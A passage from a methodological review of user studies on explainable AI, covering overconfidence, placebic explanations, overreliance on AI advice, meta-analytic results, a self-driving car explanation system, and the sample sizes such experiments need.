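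The prediction task was also flawed. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could have matched the AI about 75% of the time by always giving the true answer. They averaged only 64%. A test with balanced items, like Hase and Bansal's, might have shown a difference between the explanations. An experiment with two explanations can show that measures sometimes disagree, but not how often.

The evidence that the explanations helped at all is also weaker than it seems. People made the right decision 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. The difference between 68% and 74% was significant (*p* = .02), but the analysis treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which overstates the evidence. Even with explanations, people did no better than they would have by accepting every recommendation.

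The researchers suspect that mental effort explains the change in preferences. Participants who had to predict the AI's output had to study the explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. Those who made decisions could skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. They may even have thought the AI more competent because its explanation looked harder. The experiments did not test this theory directly.

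A third study gave it some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates and nine said they trusted them more, as in the prediction experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made people think harder about the explanations. If so, a standard way of studying how people use a tool can change how they use it. But graduate students in a laboratory may also have different preferences from online workers.

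### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, a tendency that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of four of them. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that this is partly because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together.

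In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of AI models produce the same illusion. They suspected that feature attributions would, because attributions don't show how the features interact. A person who can name the features may think they know how the model combines them.

Participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Coloured cells showed which details had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. For one request, having three or more dependants lowered the estimated risk by 7 percentage points. Participants could also view new requests and invent their own to see the model's predictions. They then explained in 50 to 100 words how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and saw how they had done.

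After each step, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it online alone. Only the group that worked alone rated their understanding before seeing any explanations.

| When they rated their understanding | With a researcher | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
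| After explaining the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their own understanding lower than before they had seen any explanations. Between exploring the explanations and seeing their test results, 63% of the first group and 72% of the second lowered their ratings. On the test, the groups averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct answers out of eight, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

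This is good evidence that people were overconfident, but it does not show that the explanations were useless or that they caused the overconfidence. On most questions, people had to place a risk in one of five bands, and their answers were closer to the truth than guesses would have been. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show how much people learned from them. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations.

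People on the video call became less confident when they tried to explain the model, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, but the online group's confidence hardly changed until they saw their test results. The online group had also spent less time exploring the explanations (3.8 minutes compared with 9.8). Asking people to explain a model before they rate their understanding may therefore do little to correct overconfidence in an ordinary online study, unless they also take a test and see the results.

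### Reading more into an explanation than it says

People can also understand an explanation and still draw false conclusions from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough that the researchers could be sure the explanations were faithful, so any mistake had to come from the reader.

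For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to tell. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a bar chart showed how important each health measurement was to a model overall. Participants could use the chart to check the statement that glucose was the most important factor. The other statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the chart did not show whether any factor raised or lowered the risk.

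In the table, the figures marked "about" are rough calculations from the researchers' published regression.

| Explanation | Correct about what it said | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% | about 27% |

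On three of the four explanations, people recognised what was missing less often than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Participants rated the map and the bar chart easiest to understand, but they also overinterpreted those two most often. A high clarity rating may therefore mean that people can read a chart, but not that they know what it doesn't tell them. For example, a loan officer who sees that credit history is the most important factor overall might wrongly conclude that it counted against a particular applicant.

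The test itself may have caused part of the pattern. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it less than twice on average. Someone who avoids that answer will do better on statements that the explanation settles and worse on the others. Each explanation also had only one statement of each kind, so some statements may just have been harder.

Participants' average confidence in their answers about missing information was 67 out of 100, far above their accuracy. Xuan and colleagues also report that people who got these questions wrong were more confident than those who got them right. This difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the other two explanations.

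### Reasons without content

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but contains no useful information. The idea comes from an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

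Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

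The researchers report that placebic explanations may create as much trust as real ones. Typical answers were the same for both kinds of explanation on most questions. But when people were asked most directly whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, the median answer was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each explanation group chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

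With ten people per group, a difference between none and four could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ .09). The placebic explanation for the meals also had some content. It told people they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, and all four who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result.

Two later experiments also tested whether people learned anything. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught online workers two chess tactics. During practice, an AI assistant recommended moves with a real explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", a placebic one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or none. On later puzzles without help, the real-explanation group scored higher than the placebic group (*p* = .024), but not significantly higher than the group given no explanations. The three groups gave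 similar satisfaction ratings, and the two explanation groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because they were incomplete, very slow or full of mistakes, which may have removed real differences between the groups or created false ones.

For *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers ran a larger and cleaner experiment. They asked 189 people to choose at what age imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The real explanation was that this person would live a long time, so they should claim later to get larger monthly payments.

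On a test without explanations, people who had seen real explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen placebic explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The error in the real-explanation group was significantly lower than in the placebic group but not significantly lower than in the group with no explanations, although the real-explanation group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either. Satisfaction with the AI was almost identical in the two explanation groups, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale.

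However, the result depends on which survey questions are used. The satisfaction questions were partly about whether people had enjoyed using the AI. Other questions were about whether the explanations had given them useful insight, and on these, real explanations had an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations. This was not significant (*p* = .09), but the study was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The advantage on the test was about 0.6 standard deviations. If both estimates are right, a study using these ratings would need about four times as many people to detect the benefit as one using the test.

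People who found the explanations more insightful tended to make smaller errors on the test (a correlation of −0.32), while satisfaction with the AI was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). Shymanski and colleagues argue that people gave higher ratings because they had done well, whatever explanation they had seen. The study can't distinguish this from the possibility that the explanations helped some people more than others, and that those people noticed.

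People do not accept every bad explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People were less likely to follow the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. A placebic control is still valuable because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of merely having one.

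### The case for ratings and prediction tests

An explanation that people dislike or ignore can't improve their decisions. Satisfaction therefore matters even if it is a poor measure of understanding, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance. Ratings and behaviour do sometimes agree. In a four-week field experiment with about 200,000 holiday rentals, *Mining the Stars* (2021) compared owners who saw explanations of their property's quality rating with owners who saw only the rating. The explanations led owners to improve their property descriptions, and 72.3% of survey answers about whether the information was helpful were positive. But because the explanations worked, the study can't show whether owners would have given lower ratings to explanations that didn't.

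People can also like an explanation without it changing their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) studied software that advises on nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often participants accepted the advice or how confident they were. Eye tracking suggested that people looked at the explanation instead of checking the shift plan.

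Prediction tests have a different advantage in that they separate understanding from reliance. If a model is usually right, an explanation can improve decisions just by persuading people to follow the model more often. A well-designed prediction test does not reward this, so a good score is evidence that people have learned how the model behaves. But people who understand a model better may still rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found that people understood an AI system better when they could discuss its explanations with a chatbot than when they used a dashboard, but both groups clearly overrelied on the system. The researchers suggest that the cause was the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

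Ratings and prediction tests also cost less than realistic studies, so researchers can use them to choose which explanations to study more realistically. Buçinca and colleagues accept that testing every new method on realistic tasks would be slow and expensive. But this kind of screening works well only if it seldom rejects explanations that would have helped. In their own decision task, choosing by preference would have rejected the explanations that showed similar plates, which were better at helping people notice the AI's mistakes. Choosing by prediction accuracy would have shown no difference. Hase and Bansal did not find a link between ratings and prediction accuracy, which is another reason not to screen by ratings alone.

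The case for filtering out an explanation is stronger when people can't read it than when they can't use it to predict the model. A loan officer who misreads a chart is unlikely to make a better decision because of it. But an explanation may reveal a particular mistake without teaching anyone how the model works in general.

Each measure supports a different claim:

| Measure | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
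|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or preference | People like the explanation and may be willing to use it | Whether they understand the model or decide better |
| Self-rated understanding | People feel that they understand | Whether they do |
| Questions about the explanation | People can read it and, if some questions have no answer, know its limits | Whether they can apply it |
| Prediction test | People can anticipate the model when they have to pay attention to it | Whether they would use this knowledge at work |
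| Decision task | The explanation improved these people's decisions with this model | Whether it would help other people, or with a model that makes different mistakes |

Even a decision task can differ greatly from real use. Buçinca and colleagues call theirs the "actual" task, but the participants were online workers paid $5 to judge photographs, and their answers didn't affect anyone's diet. The task is closer to real use than predicting the AI's answers, but a dietitian with a patient would know more, have more at stake and perhaps have more reason to read the explanation.

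## Why do different studies reach different results?

Even experiments that measure decisions directly give conflicting results. Some found that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations, some found no difference, and others found that explanations made people worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. The studies differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants, so explanations may really help more in some of them than in others. But many studies were also too small to reliably produce the same result if repeated.

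### Four experiments, four answers

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the AI's advice. They showed 300 online workers short descriptions of real people. Half the workers predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether someone in census records had a high income. Guessing would have scored 50% on either task. For each task, 50 workers had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule from Anchor explaining it. Everyone did 10 practice cases and 50 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

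The AI was correct on about 84% of the census records. Workers who saw its predictions did better than those who had no AI (*p* < .01), and so did workers who also saw explanations (*p* < .001), but these two groups did not differ significantly (*p* = .28). On the defendants, the AI was correct only about 69% of the time. Workers without the AI scored 63.7%, and neither the predictions nor the explanations made a significant difference. Explanations also had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI. Of the 200 people who saw its predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanations.

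Alufaisan and colleagues write that a lack of statistical power does not explain their result. They planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect, so their claim holds only for fairly large effects. The standard deviation of accuracy across participants was about 11 points, which gives a comparison between two groups of 50 a margin of error of about 4 points. The study could easily have missed a gain or loss of 2 points.

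*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law-school admission test. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not add to this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

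In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of flats with help from a model. The models all made predictions in an equally simple way, but some used more features than others, and only some people could see how their model worked. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings, whatever the number of features, made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

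Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Their participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze alone.

### What the pooled results show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Studies use different tasks and scales, so the analyst first converts each result into an effect size, usually the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

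$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{explanation}}-\bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

If one group averages 70%, another averages 65%, and people within each group typically differ from their group's average by about 10 points, the effect size is 0.5.

An early meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) covered only nine articles. It compared people working alone, with an AI's predictions, and with both predictions and explanations. People did better with predictions and explanations than they did alone, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions had no significant effect.

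Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, expanded the evidence to 33 studies from 27 articles:

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (95% interval) | Heterogeneity (*I*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations and no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI with explanations and AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

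Given the spread of scores in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, an effect of 0.52 would raise scores by nearly 6 percentage points, and an effect of 0.09 would raise them by about 1 point (interval 0.1 to 1.7). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the AI's predictions, and explanations add little on average.

Heterogeneity is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce. To measure it, the analyst takes each result's distance from the average, squares it, gives more weight to precise studies, and adds everything up to get *Q*. If all *k* results were estimates of the same true effect, *Q* would be about *k* − 1. The share of the variation that chance does not explain is

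$$I^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}$$

Haag had 68 comparisons between AI with explanations and AI alone, and *Q* was 133. This gives (133 − 67) / 133, or 50%.

A percentage does not show how much the true effects differ. A rough calculation from Haag's published figures suggests that the true effect would be between about −0.3 and +0.5 in 95% of settings like these. That might mean anything from a 3-point loss in accuracy to a 5-point gain. Explanations can therefore help in some settings and do harm in others even when the average effect is close to zero.

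Haag also found that five unusual results accounted for much of the heterogeneity. Without them, the average effect was almost unchanged at 0.10, but *I*² fell to 15%. Removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more consistent, and about three of the 68 would be that extreme by chance. Still, the other 63 results are fairly compatible with a single small benefit.

The kind of explanation did not account for the differences between studies. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for feature attributions was significantly above zero, but the three effects did not differ significantly (*p* = .49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals ran from roughly −0.2 to +0.2, so these results are weak evidence that the kind of explanation makes no difference.

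These averages apply only to some uses of explanations. Haag included studies in which people chose between set options while seeing the explanation. The analysis excluded studies that removed the explanations and then tested what people had learned, studies in which people predicted the model's output, and studies in which each person tried several forms of help.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) instead compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse. This does not contradict Haag's 0.52, because people can improve with an AI's help and still do worse than the AI alone, as most of Alufaisan and colleagues' participants did on the census task. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

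### Explanations in a real self-driving car

The best recent evidence that explanations can help comes from a study of a self-driving car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) developed a system called CW-Net with the car company Motional and described it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They published a later version in *Nature* in September 2026.

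The car's planner is a neural network that proposes several paths, scores each one, and chooses the highest-scoring one. CW-Net replaces the last part of this network. It estimates the probability of concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", then scores the paths using only those estimates. The dashboard shows the same estimates to the driver, so the explanation is faithful in the sense that the concepts on the screen determine the planner's choice. In simulations, the car drove about as well with CW-Net as without it.

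The researchers tested the car on a closed course or private lot with an experienced safety driver, and describe three situations in which the explanations helped:

- The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked cars, it started again.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, which the driver blamed. The display suggested that the planner had detected a stopped vehicle, although there wasn't one. The researchers removed the cone, and the car still stopped in the same place.
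- The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had no suitable information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate safety system had stopped the car.

The cyclist case is the most impressive because the car's behaviour looked perfect and only the explanation suggested a problem. The display did not show what the problem was, but according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, it gave the driver a reason for caution before the researchers had found the full cause.

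These tests had no control group, and the researchers chose to report situations in which the explanations had been useful. The planner was also a good subject for explanations. Tomov (2026), one of the researchers, who works at Motional, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that it was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps".

The 2024 version also reports an online experiment in which 120 people saw reconstructions of the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones, so that both had something to read. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Average agreement on a seven-point scale was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, an effect size of 1.58. That is many times larger than the averages in Haag's analysis.

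But this result shows only that people understood the explanations and accepted them over the driver's guess. The experiment did not test whether they could predict the car's behavior. The driver blamed the cone, the explanation was "approaching stopped vehicle", and participants then rated whether the cone was to blame. They could give the better answer just by believing the explanation, much as a rationale can reveal the answer in a prediction test.

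The *Nature* version did test prediction. The Rundown describes an online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another that analysed data from 99 people who passed attention checks. The larger study compared CW-Net's explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a demanding control because speed and steering help people predict what a car will do next. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, including during surprising events.

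MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* calls this improvement significant but gives no figure for it, and a statistically significant gain can be small. The larger study used recordings of a car driven by a person on public roads, so it does not show whether someone at the wheel of a self-driving car would notice the display and react in time. As The Rundown also reports, the researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept and say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

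The display can also be wrong about the road. In the 2024 version, CW-Net detected 77% of the concepts that were present, but only 23% of its detections were correct. A false detection can still faithfully explain why the planner braked, as one did beside the traffic cone, but a driver who took the display as a description of the road would often be misled.

Kenny and colleagues' results are compatible with the small average effect Haag found. Haag measured whether people chose the right answer, and excluded studies in which people predicted the model's behavior. An explanation may help a driver predict what a car will do without helping a loan officer judge who will repay.

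### Does the comparison explain the disagreement?

Studies reach different results in large part because they use different control groups. An AI with explanations looks very useful compared with no help, but only slightly useful compared with the same AI without explanations. Alufaisan and colleagues note that without a group that saw only predictions, they might have concluded that explanations improve decisions, which would have been wrong, or at least unsupported, on the census task.

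Even studies with an AI-only group can have different baselines. Some show this group just the prediction, while others also show the AI's confidence. People can use the confidence to judge when to be careful, so an explanation has less to add. Haag had to combine the two kinds of baseline to have enough studies, which may have contributed to the heterogeneity. But the difference in baselines cannot explain why studies with the same baseline disagree.

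### Is the AI better than the person?

If explanations make people trust an AI more, they will improve decisions when the AI is usually right, even if nobody gets better at spotting its mistakes. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the AI is right with probability *a*, and an explanation that makes people more likely to accept its advice by an amount *δ*, whether the advice is right or wrong. They gain *aδ* from accepting more right advice and lose (1 − *a*)*δ* from accepting more wrong advice, so their accuracy changes by

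$$(2a-1)\,\delta$$

Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, their accuracy rises by 6.8 points. If it is right 69% of the time, their accuracy rises by 3.8 points, and if it is right half of the time, their accuracy doesn't change. Three researchers could therefore test the same explanation and reach different conclusions about whether it helps, even though it increased acceptance by the same amount in all three experiments.

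Bansal and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had found improvements from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the person working with the AI. People in those studies could have done even better by accepting every recommendation. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose an AI about as accurate as their participants.

How much more accurate the AI is than people also limits how much its advice can help. When Alufaisan and colleagues tested predictions about defendants, people scored 63.7% alone and the AI about 69%, so accepting every AI prediction would have gained people only about 5 points. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

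Researchers can distinguish greater trust from better judgement by separately reporting how often people accept the AI's correct and incorrect advice. A useful explanation widens the gap between these rates, while a merely persuasive one raises both. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, people followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this pattern.

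### Can people use the explanation to check the answer?

Overreliance may look like laziness, but accepting advice without checking it is sometimes sensible. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In a simplified version of this argument, checking is worthwhile if

$$(1-a)\,v>c$$

where *a* is how often the person thinks the AI is right, *v* is the value of correcting a mistake, and *c* is the cost of checking.

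Suppose an online worker earns a 10p bonus for each correct answer and thinks the AI is right 85% of the time. Checking an answer is then worth at most 1.5p. If the worker normally earns £9 an hour, 30 seconds of checking takes time worth 7.5p, so it makes sense to accept the AI's answer. If an explanation cuts the check to five seconds, the time is worth only 1.25p and checking becomes worthwhile.

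If an AI draws a path through a maze, anyone can check its answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in decision studies don't allow this kind of check. A rule may show that earlier convictions led the AI to predict that a defendant would reoffend, but it doesn't show whether the defendant did. People can only judge whether the reason sounds sensible, and belief bias can affect that judgement.

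This also fits the car tests. The safety driver could test an explanation by moving the car away from the parked vehicles, and the researchers could test one by removing the cone. Someone reading a loan application can't run a similar test.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) approaches the same question by estimating how much useful information an explanation contains. It reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive and another in which they judged whether texts were positive or negative. All three explanations tested in the deception study reliably improved decisions. In the other study, the explanations improved decisions very little. The reanalysis suggests this was because they contained almost nothing about the right answer that people could not already get from the text and the AI's prediction.

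According to the same analysis, most of the potential benefit of explanations comes from helping people make better use of information they can already see. Using that information perfectly could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in the deception study and 15% in the other study. An explanation can therefore fail to help even when people's accuracy could improve considerably.

The ease of checking the AI's answer has some of the best experimental support of the suggested causes, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied it directly instead of comparing unrelated studies. But they used mazes, where every answer can be checked completely. It is less clear how much an explanation could reduce the effort of checking, for example, a medical diagnosis.

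### Are some tasks too easy or too hard?

Explanations add little when people already find a task easy. Most people can tell a positive review from a negative one but are poor at recognising fake reviews, which is consistent with the different results of the sentiment and deception studies. Similarly, in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in difficult mazes, where solving the maze without help took much more effort than checking the AI's path.

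But explanations do not help with every hard task. They did not help people predict which defendants would reoffend, which was hard mainly because the descriptions of the defendants contained little information about the outcome. The AI had the same information and did only slightly better than people, so there was little for it to explain.

When Alufaisan and colleagues designed their study, two experiments had found a benefit from explanations, one by Buçinca and colleagues with plates of food and one by Lai and Tan (2019) with hotel reviews. Both had asked people to choose between two answers, whereas some of the studies that found no benefit had asked them to estimate a number, such as the price of a home. Alufaisan and colleagues also used a choice between two answers and found no clear benefit, so the form of the answer probably does not explain the disagreement. They suggest that explanations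 may help only with highly intuitive material, such as photographs of food. This is plausible, but they formed the idea after seeing the results and did not test it.

### Do experts benefit more?

Experts may be better at recognising when an AI gives a bad reason. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on skin-cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its mistakes. A study with lay participants could therefore find serious overreliance on a system that doctors would use safely.

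This does not mean that experts gain more from explanations. Clinicians may catch mistakes because they can diagnose the patient themselves, in which case an explanation might help them less than it helps a beginner. To find out, researchers would have to give experts and beginners the same cases, with and without explanations, and compare how much the explanations help each group. The *Nature* study of the self-driving car included experts and non-experts, but it had only nine experts, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

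Differences in expertise also can't explain most of the disagreement described here. Alufaisan, Bansal, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Vasconcelos, each with colleagues, all relied on lay participants recruited online but got different results. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy or participants' knowledge of AI had an effect, because too few studies reported comparable measures.

### Are favourable results more likely to be published?

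If journals prefer positive results, small studies will tend to be published only when they happen to find a large benefit. The small studies in a meta-analysis will then show larger effects than the big ones. Haag tested for this pattern and found no sign of it (*p* = .52).

This is reassuring but not conclusive. The test often misses moderate bias, and it was not designed to detect whether researchers measured several outcomes and emphasised the best one. Haag also had to leave out eight articles because their authors did not supply the figures needed for the analysis.

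Study quality is a greater concern. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, which can come from poor randomisation, removing participants after the experiment has started, and selective reporting. In the comparison with AI alone, explanations had an average effect of 0.05 in the studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. These differences were statistically significant (*p* = .02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (*p* = .06).

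Haag concludes that the true benefit is probably smaller than the average suggests. That is reasonable, although only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias. The change from *p* = .02 to *p* = .06 also matters less than it may seem, because the estimate hardly changed. Poor methods do not always exaggerate benefits. When Haag compared AI with explanations to no help, the low-risk studies had the larger average effect (0.62 compared with 0.37), though the difference was not significant.

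### Real differences or unreliable measurement?

Two studies can disagree even if explanations work equally well in both. Suppose the true effect is 0.09 everywhere and each study compares two groups of 50 people. Each estimate will then typically be about 0.2 too high or too low. By chance alone, one study might report 0.35 and another −0.15, and readers would look for a difference between the tasks to explain the gap.

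Only about 7% of such studies would find a statistically significant effect, and roughly one in nine of those would find it in the wrong direction. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Most researchers can't afford to recruit that many, so a list of which studies found a significant benefit is a very poor guide to where explanations work.

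Studies may also seem to disagree because they measured different things. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could predict a visible model more easily but had more trouble noticing its mistakes. If one team had measured only prediction and another only how well people noticed mistakes, they would have reported opposite conclusions about the same model. Hong and Roth's different kinds of follow-up question suggest that test design can have a similar effect.

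But chance and measurement do not explain all the differences between results. Haag's studies all measured the accuracy of people's decisions, and their results still varied more than chance would predict. Within a single experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues changed the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation but kept the rest of the task the same, and overreliance changed too. This is much better evidence of a cause than a comparison between a maze study and a loan study, which differ in many ways.

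Repeating experiments exactly would help to show whether studies disagree because their findings are unreliable or because their tasks differ. If the same materials gave different results with new participants from the same population, the original finding was probably unreliable. The differences between tasks would be real if each task produced the same result as before. When Buçinca and colleagues repeated their two experiments, people again preferred different explanations in different tasks, so that finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

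## What does a controlled study cost?

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. Larger experiments cost more, and participants' pay is the easiest part of that cost to calculate.

### Calculating the sample size

Suppose people predict a model's output correctly 65% of the time without explanations, and a researcher wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 70%. She plans to compare two separate groups and to call the difference significant if *p* < .05. She also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real. The number of independent answers she needs in each group is

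$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.4375}{0.0025}=1{,}372$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much single answers vary by chance. Because the formula squares the difference between the accuracies, looking for a rise half as large takes about four times as many answers.

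Answers from the same person are not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. If each person answers *m* items, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two answers from one person, the researcher has to multiply her sample by the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 32 items per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 4.1. A researcher therefore needs 1,372 × 4.1, or about 5,625 answers per group, which requires 176 people. At $15 an hour, the rate Hase and Bansal paid, one-hour sessions for two groups cost $5,280. Testing five explanation methods against a control group costs $15,840. Neither figure includes the recruitment platform's fees or the researchers' time.

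A Bonferroni correction for the larger study's five comparisons lowers the significance threshold to *p* < .01, which raises the required sample to 262 people per group and the total pay to $23,580.

The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.1. Published results can provide a rough check on that assumption, because correlated answers make people's scores vary more than they would if everyone were equally good at the task. The scores in Baer and colleagues' experiment imply a correlation of about 0.01 in the group with the least accurate highlighting and about 0.22 in the group with fully correct highlighting. These values would change the sample from 176 people per group to roughly 60 or 340. The correlation was highest with correct highlighting because some people worked out the pattern while others kept guessing. Testing an explanation that helps only some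 readers may therefore require an especially large study.

Giving each person more items only modestly reduces the number of people needed. If everyone answered 64 items in two hours, the researcher would still need 157 people per group, and their total pay would rise from $2,640 to $4,710. Even with an unlimited number of items, she would need about 137 people per group.

### What smaller studies can detect

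Few researchers appear to do this calculation. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 111 of 126 quantitative user studies reported no power analysis. Across all the papers it reviewed, those that gave any justification for their sample size tended to have larger samples.

Some published studies are much smaller than the worked example. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues tested the explanation tools in DashAI, a program for building models without writing code, with ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the published figures, of the smallest true difference that each study had an 80% chance of detecting.

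| Study | Sample | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 352 people in two groups | 5 points |
| Baer and colleagues | 200 people in four groups | About 10 points |
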